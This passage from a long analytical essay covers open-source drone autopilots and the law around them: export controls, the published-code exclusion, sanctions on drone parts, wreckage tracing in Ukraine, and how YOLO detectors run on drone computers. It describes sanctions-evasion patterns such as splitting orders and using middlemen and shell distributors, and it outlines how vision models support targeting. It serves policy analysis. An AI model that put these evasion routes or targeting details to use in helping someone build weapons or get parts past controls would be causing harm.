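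The Dronecode split supports the critics' point that companies take licences seriously. Qualcomm, Intel and 3D Robotics would hardly have worked so hard to avoid the GPL if they had expected to ignore it. Auterion has investors and government contracts to protect, so it would probably have obeyed a no-weapons clause in PX4. But it could then have written or bought another autopilot, and its customers would have paid more and waited longer.

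Stallman is more convincing about the other users. The Islamic State would have ignored the licence, and the Russian volunteers who release "Totalitarian Betaflight" have little reason to fear a foreign copyright claim. A ban would therefore have restrained companies that legally supply Ukraine more than the people attacking it. A developer who wants no part in any war might still prefer that result, but most developers who want a ban probably don't have Ukraine's suppliers in mind.

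Stallman does leave developers one form of influence, which is to decline to write features for purposes they dislike, as ArduPilot's team does. Its members can refuse to work on weapons without trying to control how millions of strangers use the software, but they cannot stop their ordinary work from being used in a war. Brock would leave the rest to the law, which can punish a criminal who attacks someone with an ArduPilot drone but cannot punish an enemy army that does the same.

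## Export law and published code: why the software stayed free

Export control laws require government permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, and the lists include autopilots. One list mentions Kalman filtering, the method ArduPilot uses to combine its sensor readings. Anyone can still download ArduPilot and PX4 freely because American and European law exempts software that is already public. This exemption, called the published exclusion, covers the code but not the boards that run it or the engineers who know it best.

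### Range, payload and the missile regime

The United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of long-range missiles. Its members, now 35, agree on a list of controlled items, which each applies through its own export law rather than through a treaty. The current list, MTCR (2024), has two categories.

Category I includes complete drones that can deliver at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Members treat requests to export these with a "strong presumption of denial", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Category II includes all other drones with a range of 300 kilometres, whatever they carry. It also includes drones with a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres, if they can steer themselves or fly beyond the operator's sight, because a crop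 sprayer could spread a chemical weapon. Governments have more freedom to approve exports in Category II.

Range means the distance a drone could fly one way in still air with full tanks, even if its radio link doesn't reach that far. A survey drone that can fly 150 kilometres out and 150 back therefore has a range of 300 kilometres, which puts it on the list. The table applies these tests to drones from Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine as if they were being exported.

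| Drone | Reported range or load | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| FP-5 Flamingo | Up to 3,000 km, up to 1,150 kg | Category I |
| FP-1 | Up to 2,700 km, up to 60 kg | Category II |
| Crop-spraying drone | Tank of more than 20 litres | Category II |
| Home-built aeroplanes at Khmeimim | About 100 km | Not listed |
| Spider's Web quadcopter | 1.6 kg | Not listed |

The regime's founders worried about missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, so most of the small drones that armed groups have used fall outside it. It also does not stop a country from building long-range drones for its own army, as Ukraine does.

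The list names "automatic pilots" and covers flight instrument systems that contain one, if the system is designed or modified for a rocket or drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more. Other entries cover flight-control systems for Category I vehicles and navigation systems accurate to 200 metres or better for long-range vehicles.

ArduPilot with an ordinary GPS receiver is accurate to a few metres, so the accuracy test wouldn't exempt it. A hobby board falls outside the autopilot entry because nobody designed or modified it for a long-range vehicle. Some other entries use the broader phrase "usable in", which covers anything suitable for the purpose. If the autopilot entry had used that phrase, it would probably have covered the Cube Orange board seen in FP-1 wreckage.

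The list also covers the software that makes these systems work together, and mentions Kalman filtering there. It then exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software that people may pass on freely. Code under the GPL qualifies, because copyright conditions don't affect the exemption. But a note limits the exemption to "general purpose, mass market" software. A program installed in a million vehicles has a mass market, but a government could argue that flight control is not a general purpose. National laws are clearer about this.

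### Flight time, wind and swarms

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has a separate entry for civilian drones. Members copy it into their own law, and the American version is in a Federal Register rule (2026). The entry covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's natural sight and stay up for at least an hour. A drone that can stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour is covered only if it is designed to take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour (25 knots) or more.

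An FPV drone that covers 30 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour flies for 18 minutes, so the entry doesn't cover it. A quadcopter that can stay up for 45 minutes is covered only if it also meets the entry's wind requirement. The entry also covers a few parts, including equipment for turning a crewed aircraft into a drone and certain engines for very high altitudes, but it doesn't mention ordinary flight controllers.

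Weapons come under different rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), through which the US State Department controls items on the US Munitions List. The list, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, includes armed drones, as well as flight controls that steer an aircraft away from a threat without pilot input. Attaching a warhead to an FPV drone therefore puts it on the list, even though it flies for only 18 minutes.

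The Munitions List also covers drone flight control "with swarming capability". To qualify, the drones must interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and must be able to adapt to a changing situation in real time or, if armed, coordinate their targeting. A light show in which every drone follows a stored path would not seem to qualify. The 50 ArduPilot aeroplanes that the Naval Postgraduate School flew together in 2015 come closer, depending on how autonomous they were. Because the entry also applies to unarmed drones, it is the part of the list most likely to affect an open-source project.

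Annex I of the European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, combines the lists of several international groups. The latest update took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Its additions include quantum computers and equipment for making semiconductors. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records that the update also brought the annex into line with the 2024 missile list. National governments still decide on exports of weapons.

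### Looser American rules for finished drones

The United States has been making drones easier to export. In 2020 the Trump administration began treating some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour, and the Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it does those of crewed fighter aircraft. Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, large drones that can carry missiles.

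The United States had withheld its large drones from Ukraine because it feared Russia would capture the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. Ukraine built its own long-range drones instead.

In September 2025, the State Department also removed anti-jamming systems for satellite navigation from the Munitions List. It had concluded that they no longer gave a critical military or intelligence advantage, according to Crowell & Moring's *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept. 15, 2025* (2025). In August 2026, it removed some civil aircraft with protective equipment, but these fell under a different entry from the one on swarming (KPMG, *US State Department removes survivability enhanced aircraft USML controls*, 2026).

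The Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods, eased its own rules on 20 January 2026. Civilian drones that fly for less than an hour no longer need an export licence for most Wassenaar countries. Previously, those on the control list could be exported without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers can now be exported to close partners under a simpler procedure, provided they cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The department reasoned that consumers could now buy drones with capabilities that had once given armies an advantage. It expected only 30 fewer licence applications a year, which suggests that the old rule had affected few sales.

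These changes made little difference to free autopilots, which could already go anywhere.

### What counts as published

Under the Commerce Department's published exclusion, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software falls outside the department's export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, regardless of what the software does or who downloads it. Under an older official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), source code on paper or disk in a public library was also outside the rules, even if the publisher also sold it at a profit.

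The GPL lets anyone pass ArduPilot on. Programmers who want to keep their code away from armies might prefer a licence that prohibits giving it to soldiers. But that would restrict the code's dissemination, so it might no longer count as published. The programmers could then need an export licence for software that had not needed one before.

The EU reaches much the same result through a General Software Note at the front of its list, which overrides the list's software entries and exempts any software "in the public domain". Unlike the missile regime, the older version of the note reproduced by EU Monitor does not limit the exemption to general-purpose software.

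The State Department's exclusion for weapons information is narrower. Its definition of the public domain, reprinted by the trade-law site CustomsMobile, includes bookshops, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States, but doesn't mention websites. Other kinds of public release need government approval first. The Export Law Blog points out that nearly every public library has internet terminals, so the definition arguably includes the web by accident. The department once proposed adding internet posting, but with an exception that, in the blog's view, "eats up the entire definition". As of February 2026, the list still didn't include websites.

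Most autopilot code avoids this problem because it isn't on the Munitions List. The State Department's test for "specially designed" excludes software developed for both military and civilian products, or for general use. Developers must be able to prove this with documents from the time of development. An open-source project can do so more easily than most companies, because its discussions and every change to its code are public and dated. But a volunteer who wrote software to divide targets among armed drones could not safely assume that posting it online made it exempt.

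### Bernstein and the right to publish code

The American exclusion rests partly on free speech, and the best-known test of that argument concerned encryption. In the early 1990s the Munitions List covered encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

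A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one. The majority thought cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations, and objected to a system that let officials block publication without clear standards or prompt court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something.

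The court soon withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before more judges. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules on published encryption code, and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court ruled that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, though it added that the government may consider what the code can do.

An autopilot's source code has a similar claim to protection, because students learn control engineering from it and developers argue about it line by line. The claim is weaker for the ready-to-install files that ArduPilot also publishes, because few people can read them and the Bernstein majority limited its ruling to source code. The Commerce Department's exclusion covers both the source code and the ready-to-install files.

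Unlike most published software, published encryption software stays under the Commerce Department's export rules unless its source code meets further conditions. A drone project that wanted to encrypt its radio link would have to check those conditions.

### The files for printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take the files down because they might be weapons data that needed a licence. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, according to press reports, and copies stayed online elsewhere.

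Wilson's group sued in 2015. The courts refused to let it repost the files while the case continued, and the appeals court avoided deciding whether they were protected speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and blocked the agreement. Two years later the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. That move would have freed the files from export controls under the exclusion for published material.

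The Commerce Department therefore wrote an exception. Files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun, or its frame or receiver, stay under export control even after someone posts them. Written descriptions and ordinary drawings can still count as published.

A government could draft a similar exception for autopilots, since a user can load ArduPilot's compiled files straight onto a board. But that exception would affect every farmer and surveyor who relied on the software, unless it applied only to functions with no civilian purpose. The exception for pistol frame files places little burden on other people because such a file has only one use.

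### Why science and futility also count

Research needs some freedom from export control too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts research that researchers intend to publish. Without such rules, a university could need a licence to show code to its foreign students, because American law treats sharing controlled information with a foreigner in the country as an export. An open project with contributors in dozens of countries would have the same problem with every proposed change.

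The last reason the software stayed free is that restricting it would have been futile. Once many people have copied a file, a licence requirement mostly burdens those who obey the law, and the gun files show how little time a government has to act before that happens. The argument is weaker before the first release, when nobody else has a copy. In 2009 an American order might have delayed ArduPilot, but the French academy behind Paparazzi had already published its own autopilot, and the Zurich students were outside American jurisdiction. Keeping free autopilots from the public would have required an international order.

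### One autopilot under three sets of rules

Suppose an American programmer writes an autopilot for survey drones and posts its source code. Because the code is published, the Commerce Department's rules do not apply. If a missile maker in Iran downloads it, the programmer has broken no export rule. The result would be the same if the programmer had written the code in Europe.

Sanctions can still affect the services around the code. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns researchers that sending even public information to a sanctioned country may require a licence. In 2019 GitHub, the website that hosts ArduPilot's and PX4's code, cut off private projects and paid services for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions, but left public code open to them.

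If the programmer installs the same software on flight controllers and sells them abroad, export rules apply, because the exclusion for published material covers software and technical information but not physical products. An ordinary flight controller would probably not be on a control list, and the seller could send it to most countries without a licence. But end-use controls restrict an otherwise unrestricted item when the supplier knows it will serve a forbidden purpose or user, such as a company that makes long-range attack drones for Iran. The American rule requires a licence for any item under the Commerce Department's rules that will go into a missile or drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more in certain countries, including Iran and China. The EU's dual-use regulation has a similar rule for unlisted goods intended for missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological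 weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

These rules depend on what the seller knows, and a dealer who sells one board at a time may know very little. Enforcing them against parts is a separate, hard problem.

Finally, suppose a foreign missile maker hires the programmer to adapt the autopilot to its missile. Under the State Department's rules, this is a "defense service", which includes helping foreigners design, modify or use a weapon. The programmer needs a licence for this work even though the code is public. The adapted version may also count as weapons data if the company keeps it private. Americans working abroad need permission too, according to WorldECR's (2020) account of official guidance, so the programmer couldn't avoid the requirement by moving. The programmer might be able to do the same work for a British or Australian company without an individual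 licence, under an exemption that took effect in September 2024.

European rules on technical assistance are less uniform. Under the dual-use regulation, providers need permission to assist with listed items if the authorities have told them about a forbidden use, but not if they only pass on public information. National laws cover assistance with weapons.

The American definition of a defence service doesn't require payment, so a volunteer who answers a missile maker's questions on a forum might be providing one, even if every fact in the answer is in the public manual. ArduPilot's refusal to discuss military matters on its forum was therefore safer for American volunteers, whatever the reason for it. The State Department proposed revisions to the definition in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2024, and the last was still pending in September 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025).

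Auterion, which is based in Virginia, works on both public code and military drones. Its engineers can add a stability improvement to the public version of PX4 without an export licence. If they then help a Ukrainian manufacturer fit the same improvement to an attack drone, the company presumably needs one.

### No known attempt to restrict autopilot code

No government appears to have ordered ArduPilot, PX4 or Betaflight to withdraw its code or apply for an export licence. American regulators were wary of hobby autopilots early on, but the US military later used both ArduPilot and PX4. A restriction would then have hurt projects the military relied on.

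Governments have focused their controls on hardware and particular buyers rather than on published code. The entry on swarming comes closest to limiting what an open drone project may publish, but it covers only one function. Under these rules, even the ArduPilot features used in Operation Spider's Web counted as ordinary civilian software.

### Loophole or principle

The exclusion looks like a loophole if export control is meant to keep useful technology from hostile armies. An engineer may go to prison for privately sending a missile-guidance program to one foreign company, but a hobbyist needs no permission to publish a similar autopilot that any army can download. The missile regime's members thought autopilots and navigation software important enough to list, but the exclusion exempts public versions however good they are. ArduPilot is now much better than it was in 2009.

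Supporters of the exclusion can answer that the engineer is helping a chosen customer gain an advantage over others, while the hobbyist has no customer and publishes code that defenders can learn from as well as attackers. Ukraine and Russia, for example, both benefited from Betaflight. This answer is less convincing for a group that attacks civilians, because its victims gain nothing from having the same autopilot.

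The better argument for the exclusion is that without it, officials would have to decide in advance which engineering knowledge people may publish. This happened with encryption in the Bernstein case, where a student needed the government's permission to share his own mathematics. Similar control over autopilot code would have burdened thousands of volunteers and civilian users. It would have done little to prevent most of the weapons described so far, because their users had other ways to get an autopilot.

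The exclusion is therefore a sound rule for autopilots, but it can have exceptions. The United States has already made them for encryption and printed guns, and the exception for guns shows that a government can restrict a narrow class of files while leaving general knowledge alone. Such an exception makes most sense when a file is close to a finished weapon, has few harmless uses and is not yet widely available. Software that coordinates the targeting of armed swarms could meet all three conditions, while ordinary autopilot code meets none. American officials also applied the exclusion to AI in January 2025, when a short-lived rule on exporting model weights exempted weights that developers had already published.

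## Controls on drone parts: what could still be restricted

Export controls don't cover published autopilot code, so governments that want to keep drones from an enemy have restricted hardware instead. People can copy code without limit, but each drone needs its own motors, chips and flight controllers, many of which come from China. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the London institute RUSI, cites an estimate that China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts.

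### Chinese export licences

In September 2023 China began requiring licences to export certain drone engines, infrared cameras, targeting lasers, radios and anti-drone systems. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), exporters also could not sell less capable drones abroad if they knew, or should have known, that the drones were for military use. A government spokesperson quoted by China Daily (2023) said that "export controls are not bans on exports" and that civilian sales could continue.

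A revision in July 2024 kept the rule against military sales, the state newspaper Global Times reported. The rule applied to complete drones, but both armies in Ukraine were buying parts and assembling drones themselves. Many of those parts didn't need a licence. An engine needed one only if its continuous power exceeded 16 kilowatts, many times the power of an FPV drone's motor, and Mayer Brown's summary of the new controls lists no flight controllers.

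China widened its controls on 18 November 2026. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号* (2026) requires a licence for autopilots specially designed for drones. It gives a customs code for them, so it probably covers flight controllers rather than software. The entry sets no minimum performance, so it may even cover hobby boards.

*商务部等三部门：未经许可不得出口特定无人驾驶航空器相关物项* (Dong, 2026) also lists electric motors of 3 kilowatts or more, carbon-fibre propellers, and software or technology for flight control, navigation and swarms. A Chinese company may therefore need permission to send its own flight software abroad. The rule can do little to restrict ArduPilot, because anyone can download it from an American website.

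The revision made some exports easier. Drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and handle strong gusts are still on the list, but exporters now only have to file details before each shipment (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). The entry for crop sprayers covers those with tanks of more than 80 litres, four times the missile regime's threshold. The ministry said it was responding to changes in the industry, and a Chinese magazine editor told Chen that drones once considered sensitive were now common in farming and power-line inspection.

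Ukraine cautiously welcomed the tighter rules. Its sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said the list included engines for the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed 136 attack drone (Vivdych, *Licensed, not banned*, 2026). He added that Ukraine had given China details of the parts and their makers, but some critical parts were still uncontrolled (The Moscow Times, *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia*, 2026). The rules have been in force for less than three weeks, and their effect will depend on which licences China grants.

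### Sanctions and the allied priority list

On 24 February 2025, Australia made it a crime to supply drones or drone parts, including civilian ones, if they end up in Russia or in certain Ukrainian regions under Russian control. The ban covers two whole customs categories, so it applies even to drones with a short range or a small engine.

The Australian Sanctions Office (2025) warns exporters that some buyers order parts separately, under vague names such as "electronics" or "flight controllers", and assemble the drone later. Others use middlemen or false paperwork. The office advises sellers to find out who the final user is and to put "no Russia" clauses in their contracts. A seller can take these steps with its own customer, but has much less influence over whoever buys from that customer.

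Many of the electronics in a drone are general-purpose parts. The same chip can go into a tractor, a phone mast or a missile, and older control lists did not cover most of these parts. The G7 countries and the European Union therefore highlighted them in a Common High Priority List, which they updated in February 2024. It covers 50 customs categories in four tiers. The top tier is integrated circuits that few companies make and that Russia cannot easily produce. Controls on AI chips follow similar reasoning. Lower tiers include radio electronics, simpler components and machine tools.

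The priority list identifies which shipments exporters and customs officers should check most carefully. Hayes (2025) explains in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* that the list itself bans nothing, because existing controls and sanctions already cover the goods. A British exporter that cannot show it made reasonable checks may be threatened with prosecution.

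### What investigators found in the wreckage

Hayes, an export-control consultant, wrote the study with Conflict Armament Research, the organisation that traced the Islamic State's quadcopters. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) published it. Field investigators in Ukraine photographed recovered weapons, recorded the markings on their parts and asked manufacturers where each part had gone. They sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025.

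The investigators have documented over 12,000 parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. The study gives these origins for a sample of 3,211 parts from Russian missiles and drones.

| Weapon | Foreign | Russian | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 52.5% | 36.2% | 11.2% |
| Drones | 67.7% | 7.4% | 24.9% |

Excluding parts of unknown origin, about 90 per cent of the drone parts were foreign, compared with 59 per cent of the missile parts. In a separate analysis of 20 Shahed-type drones, investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 parts, and all but 15 were foreign.

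These figures come from the wreckage investigators could reach, so they may not represent all Russian weapons. Investigators also cannot tell from a chip's brand where it was made, and some of the parts were counterfeit. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as the one for the Shaheds.

The debris shows that Russia depends on imports, but a foreign part in a wreck may have left its maker before any ban. Production dates help investigators tell whether it did. They found dates on 466 parts of a Kh-69 cruise missile that Russia built in the spring of 2024. Russian parts made up 29 per cent of those dated 2021 and 90 per cent of those dated 2023. Russia may have replaced foreign parts with its own, or it may have been using up older foreign stock. In either case, few new foreign parts went into this missile, though one missile is not enough to tell how common that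 was.

Cheap drones are different because Russia uses them up so fast that it needs a constant supply of new electronics. By one estimate, it built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024.

Trade records can show this flow more directly than wreckage can. In December 2022 Byrne, Watling and colleagues published *The Orlan Complex*, an investigation by RUSI with Reuters and the Russian news outlet iStories into the Orlan-10, a Russian drone that finds targets for artillery. With an Orlan overhead, Russian guns could fire within three minutes of finding a target, compared with about 20 minutes without one.

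The team examined parts from Orlan drones in Ukraine and compared them with customs, financial and court records. The drones relied on foreign microcontrollers, satellite-navigation receivers and pressure sensors. Their maker had been under US sanctions since 2016, yet companies closely linked to it sharply increased their imports of important Western parts after the 2022 invasion. Some of the largest suppliers were in Hong Kong. An American company shipped controlled parts to two Russian firms, violating US export rules.

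The sanctions clearly did not stop the supply in those first months, but they may still have had some effect despite the increase. Russia was fighting a much larger war and needed more drones, and it may have bought extra parts in case the supply stopped.

### A rangefinder from South Africa

In August 2025 Vlasiuk reported that a Russian Garpiya-A1, a long-range attack drone modelled on the Shahed, contained a laser rangefinder made by LightWare, a company in Pretoria. Ukrainian intelligence later added the sensor to its own list of foreign parts. Civilian drones use such sensors to land safely and avoid obstacles, and the current version costs $279, according to DroneXL.

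LightWare said it had stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in 2022 and that someone must have bought the sensor elsewhere. It asks customers to declare who will use its products but cannot track the products after a distributor resells them. According to Polity (2025), the company also said it did not need export permits because its equipment was for civilian use. South Africa's arms-control authority said the firm was not registered to trade in dual-use goods and that inspectors would visit to look into its business.

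LightWare stopped making this model in 2020, so the sensor could have reached Russia before the invasion, when selling it there broke no embargo. A dealer could also have sold old stock to Russia later. The discovery shows that the part was useful in a weapon, but not that LightWare's precautions failed.

A tighter rule might have made LightWare register, but it would not have stopped the diversion of a sensor that had already been sold. Preventing that would have required tracking a cheap civilian part through every resale.

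### The Cube Orange in the Klyn

The Cube Orange, an Australian flight controller made by CubePilot, was found in a Russian Klyn attack drone in March 2026. The first evidence was photographs of the wreckage from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as Flash, as reported in Militarnyi's *Components of New Russian Klyn Kamikaze Drone Have Been Revealed*. Ukraine's military intelligence also published a breakdown of the drone, which listed a Chinese motor, an American Nvidia computer and a Holybro satellite-navigation module, according to RBC-Ukraine.

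The Holybro module and CubePilot's Cube ended up in the same Russian weapon, even though Holybro refuses to sell to Russia or for military drones of any kind, and CubePilot openly supports Ukraine. In July 2026, after the discovery, CubePilot said it was "proud to supply the guidance systems" for Ukraine's fight, as quoted in Australian Aviation's *Aussie UAS supplier warns of suspected cyber attack*.

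Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules* takes the Western parts as a sign that Russia is evading sanctions. That is likely, but neither the photographs nor the breakdown shows who sold the Cube or when. Australia's ban began in February 2025 and the Klyn first appeared in public that October, so a dealer could have sold the board before the ban, or a buyer outside Australia could have bought it without saying where it was going.

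China Aviation News says that export controls prevent Russia from buying Cubes in bulk through normal channels. It notes that the boards had not been common in Russian drones and that the Klyn was the first in which investigators found one. That rarity is consistent with the claim, but Russia may also have had little need for Cubes. Their three sets of motion sensors make sense in an expensive long-range drone, but a cheap FPV drone can fly with a much simpler board.

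Cubes could run short without causing a shortage of flight controllers, because ArduPilot and PX4 run on boards from many manufacturers, several of them Chinese. Tollast notes that the Molniya, another Russian attack drone, uses the STM32F405, a processor found on many hobby flight controllers. STMicroelectronics makes that processor and those in the newest Cube. A factory that can buy the chips can make its own boards and install free software on them.

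Open-source autopilot software makes controls on flight controllers less effective. A user who can't buy one board can run ArduPilot on another and keep most of the features. If an autopilot worked only on its maker's board, blocking sales of that board would also keep the software out of new drones.

The maker of a drone as expensive as the Klyn could afford smuggled autopilot boards. China Aviation News puts the Klyn's price at about $55,000. If a smuggler charged $1,250 for a Cube that normally costs $250, the extra $1,000 would add less than 2 per cent to the drone's cost. Smuggling thousands of boards would still be harder than smuggling a few, and the Klyn is rare.

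### Price, delay and substitution

Controls can do some good without stopping every shipment, because they may make weapons more expensive, slower to build or less reliable. The evidence for each effect is thin.

Tollast cites reports that the prices of some drone parts had tripled by early 2024. The increase followed China's first controls, but Russia and Ukraine were also competing for the same parts, so demand may explain much of it. FPV drones remained affordable, with a typical one still costing less than $500 in 2025.

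The best evidence about delay comes from a Shahed drone that fell in Ukraine on 22 April 2023. It contained a power converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January, so the part went from the factory to use in the war in about 14 weeks. One part cannot give an average, but it shows how quickly the supply chain could work when a component came from outside the countries that had imposed sanctions.

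Western controls forced Russian companies to change suppliers. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for missiles, stopped buying from Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China. Hayes thinks this was common. Changing suppliers must have delayed some companies and raised their costs, but nobody has published a good estimate of either effect.

Russia now depends more on China as a result. The Moscow Times cites a Bloomberg report that Russia got nearly 90 per cent of its sanctioned technology from or through China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If China enforced its rules strictly, it could therefore do far more damage to Russian drone production than Australia or the EU could.

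So far, Chinese restrictions may have hurt Ukraine at least as much as Russia. Tollast reports that direct Chinese drone shipments to Russia over six months were worth $14.5 million, 72 times the value of those to Ukraine. He dates this to the first half of 2024, but the newspaper article he cites appeared in September 2023, so the figures almost certainly describe the months before the controls took full effect. They also leave out purchases through other countries. In October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister claimed that his country was buying 60 per cent of DJI's output.

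Ukrainians have described losing orders for fibre-optic cable to Russian buyers after Chinese sellers had accepted their offers. Ukraine still needs Chinese parts, and Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* describes a waiver of EU procurement rules that reflects this dependence. A strict Chinese ban on parts for both armies would therefore harm Ukraine too.

The quality of the parts is even harder to assess. Manufacturers confirmed that some parts bearing their names were counterfeit, but the IISS study gives no failure rates. The Klyn uses an Nvidia computer model launched in 2017, but Ukrainian investigators found a much newer Nvidia computer in a Geran. The Klyn's designers may therefore have chosen the older model because they knew it, rather than because Russia could not get a better one.

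The controls probably made Russian drone production more expensive and more dependent on China without coming close to stopping it. In 2025, Hayes thought it was too early to judge the priority list. A proper assessment would need to compare what Russia paid for parts with what other buyers paid, and estimate how many drones Russia would have built without the controls.

### Where tighter controls might help

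Parts are usually sold several times before they reach a weapon. Conflict Armament Research traced hundreds of supply chains and found that many led to the same handful of large distributors. Watching those distributors closely would be easier than watching every factory that makes a voltage regulator. It would still require cooperation from authorities where the distributors operate, including Hong Kong, where it is easy to set up a company without an office.

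Hayes suggests a new end-use control that would apply to any item, listed or not, if the exporter had reason to suspect a forbidden use. British and European rules depend more on what exporters know or what the authorities have told them. Under Hayes's proposal, a distributor could no longer ignore obvious warning signs, such as a new company with no website ordering thousands of navigation chips. The main weakness, which Hayes acknowledges, is that many parts come from countries that would not adopt the rule.

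Large orders are the best target for controls, because an army that needs a million flight controllers has to buy them from factories or wholesalers. No realistic control would prevent a group that needs ten drones from buying the parts at hobby shops.

### American limits on foreign drones

US restrictions on drone hardware are meant to protect American buyers rather than to keep parts from hostile armies. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their critical parts. These parts include flight controllers, motors, cameras and related software, according to chinatechbite's *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything*. Products that never needed FCC approval, such as generic batteries, still do not need it.

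Officials gave three reasons: foreign drones might collect sensitive data, someone abroad might control their software, and the United States relied too much on foreign suppliers. None of these reasons concerns owners using drones as weapons. A criminal can misuse an American drone as easily as a Chinese one, and a Russian factory can buy motors without the FCC's approval.

In January 2026 the FCC exempted parts that the Pentagon had cleared, including the Cube Orange and CubePilot's other approved products, as Mortimer reports in *Australian tech firm CubePilot secures long-term role in US drone supply chain*. Two months later, Ukrainians found a Cube Orange in the Klyn. This discovery did not make the exemption a mistake, because a board can be safe for an American agency to use and still be useful to Russia.

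China has used its own controls to pressure American manufacturers. It held back batteries from the drone maker Skydio in December 2024. In June 2026 it added ten American organisations, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, to its export control list (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Since August it has reviewed exports of listed drones and parts to the United States case by case, with no simplified licences (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026).

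The United States wants more of the drone industry at home. It announced tariffs on imported drones on the same day that it eased export rules for some American ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Tollast reports that some non-Chinese parts cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones, so moving production will be expensive. If the move succeeds, American buyers will be less exposed to Chinese pressure. But more countries will then make drone parts, and a government that wants to keep those parts from an enemy will need more suppliers to cooperate.

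## Open vision models on drones: where free autopilots meet free AI

The wrecked Klyn held an Nvidia computer as well as its Cube Orange. A flight controller can keep a drone level and fly it to a set of coordinates, but it cannot identify what is there. A second computer, connected to a camera, can find a lorry or a fuel tank in the image and work out which way to steer. Much of the software for this is also free. Ukrainian drone makers have built on openly released vision models, and Russian makers reportedly have too.

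### How a detector finds objects

The best-known free detection models are the YOLO family, short for "You Only Look Once". Joseph Redmon, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, introduced the first version with colleagues in 2016. YOLO locates and identifies the objects in a picture in a single pass, whereas some earlier systems first picked out promising regions and then examined each one. The single pass makes YOLO fast enough for live video.

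The network divides the picture into a grid. *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) explains that the network predicts a fixed number of boxes for each cell. Five numbers describe each box: two for its position, two for its size and one for the network's confidence that the box contains an object. The network also gives a score for each kind of object it has learned to recognise. The software then discards low-scoring boxes and duplicates.

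*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) divides each picture into three grids, from coarse to fine, so that it can find both large and small objects, and predicts three boxes per cell. For a picture 320 pixels square, the grids have 10, 20 and 40 cells a side, which makes 2,100 cells and 6,300 possible boxes, nearly all of them empty. On a graphics card of the time, the model processed a picture in 22 milliseconds, or about 45 pictures a second. A drone flying at 40 metres per second travels less than a metre in 22 milliseconds.

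Training a detector takes a large set of labelled pictures and a lot of computing. Running it takes much less computing because the weights are already fixed, but still far too much for a flight controller. The main part of YOLOv3 does about 19 billion operations on a small picture, so a processor that does 200 million a second would need about a minute and a half. Graphics chips do many of these operations at once. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with such a chip, costs several hundred dollars, and the company told Tom's Hardware that it sells the modules to students, developers and start-ups.

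Simpler jobs need less computing power. A computer the size of a credit card can compare the ground with stored pictures, or keep a drone pointed at an object that an operator has chosen, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026). The study lists the more powerful Jetson for drones that must detect and classify possible targets.

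### Why jamming created the demand

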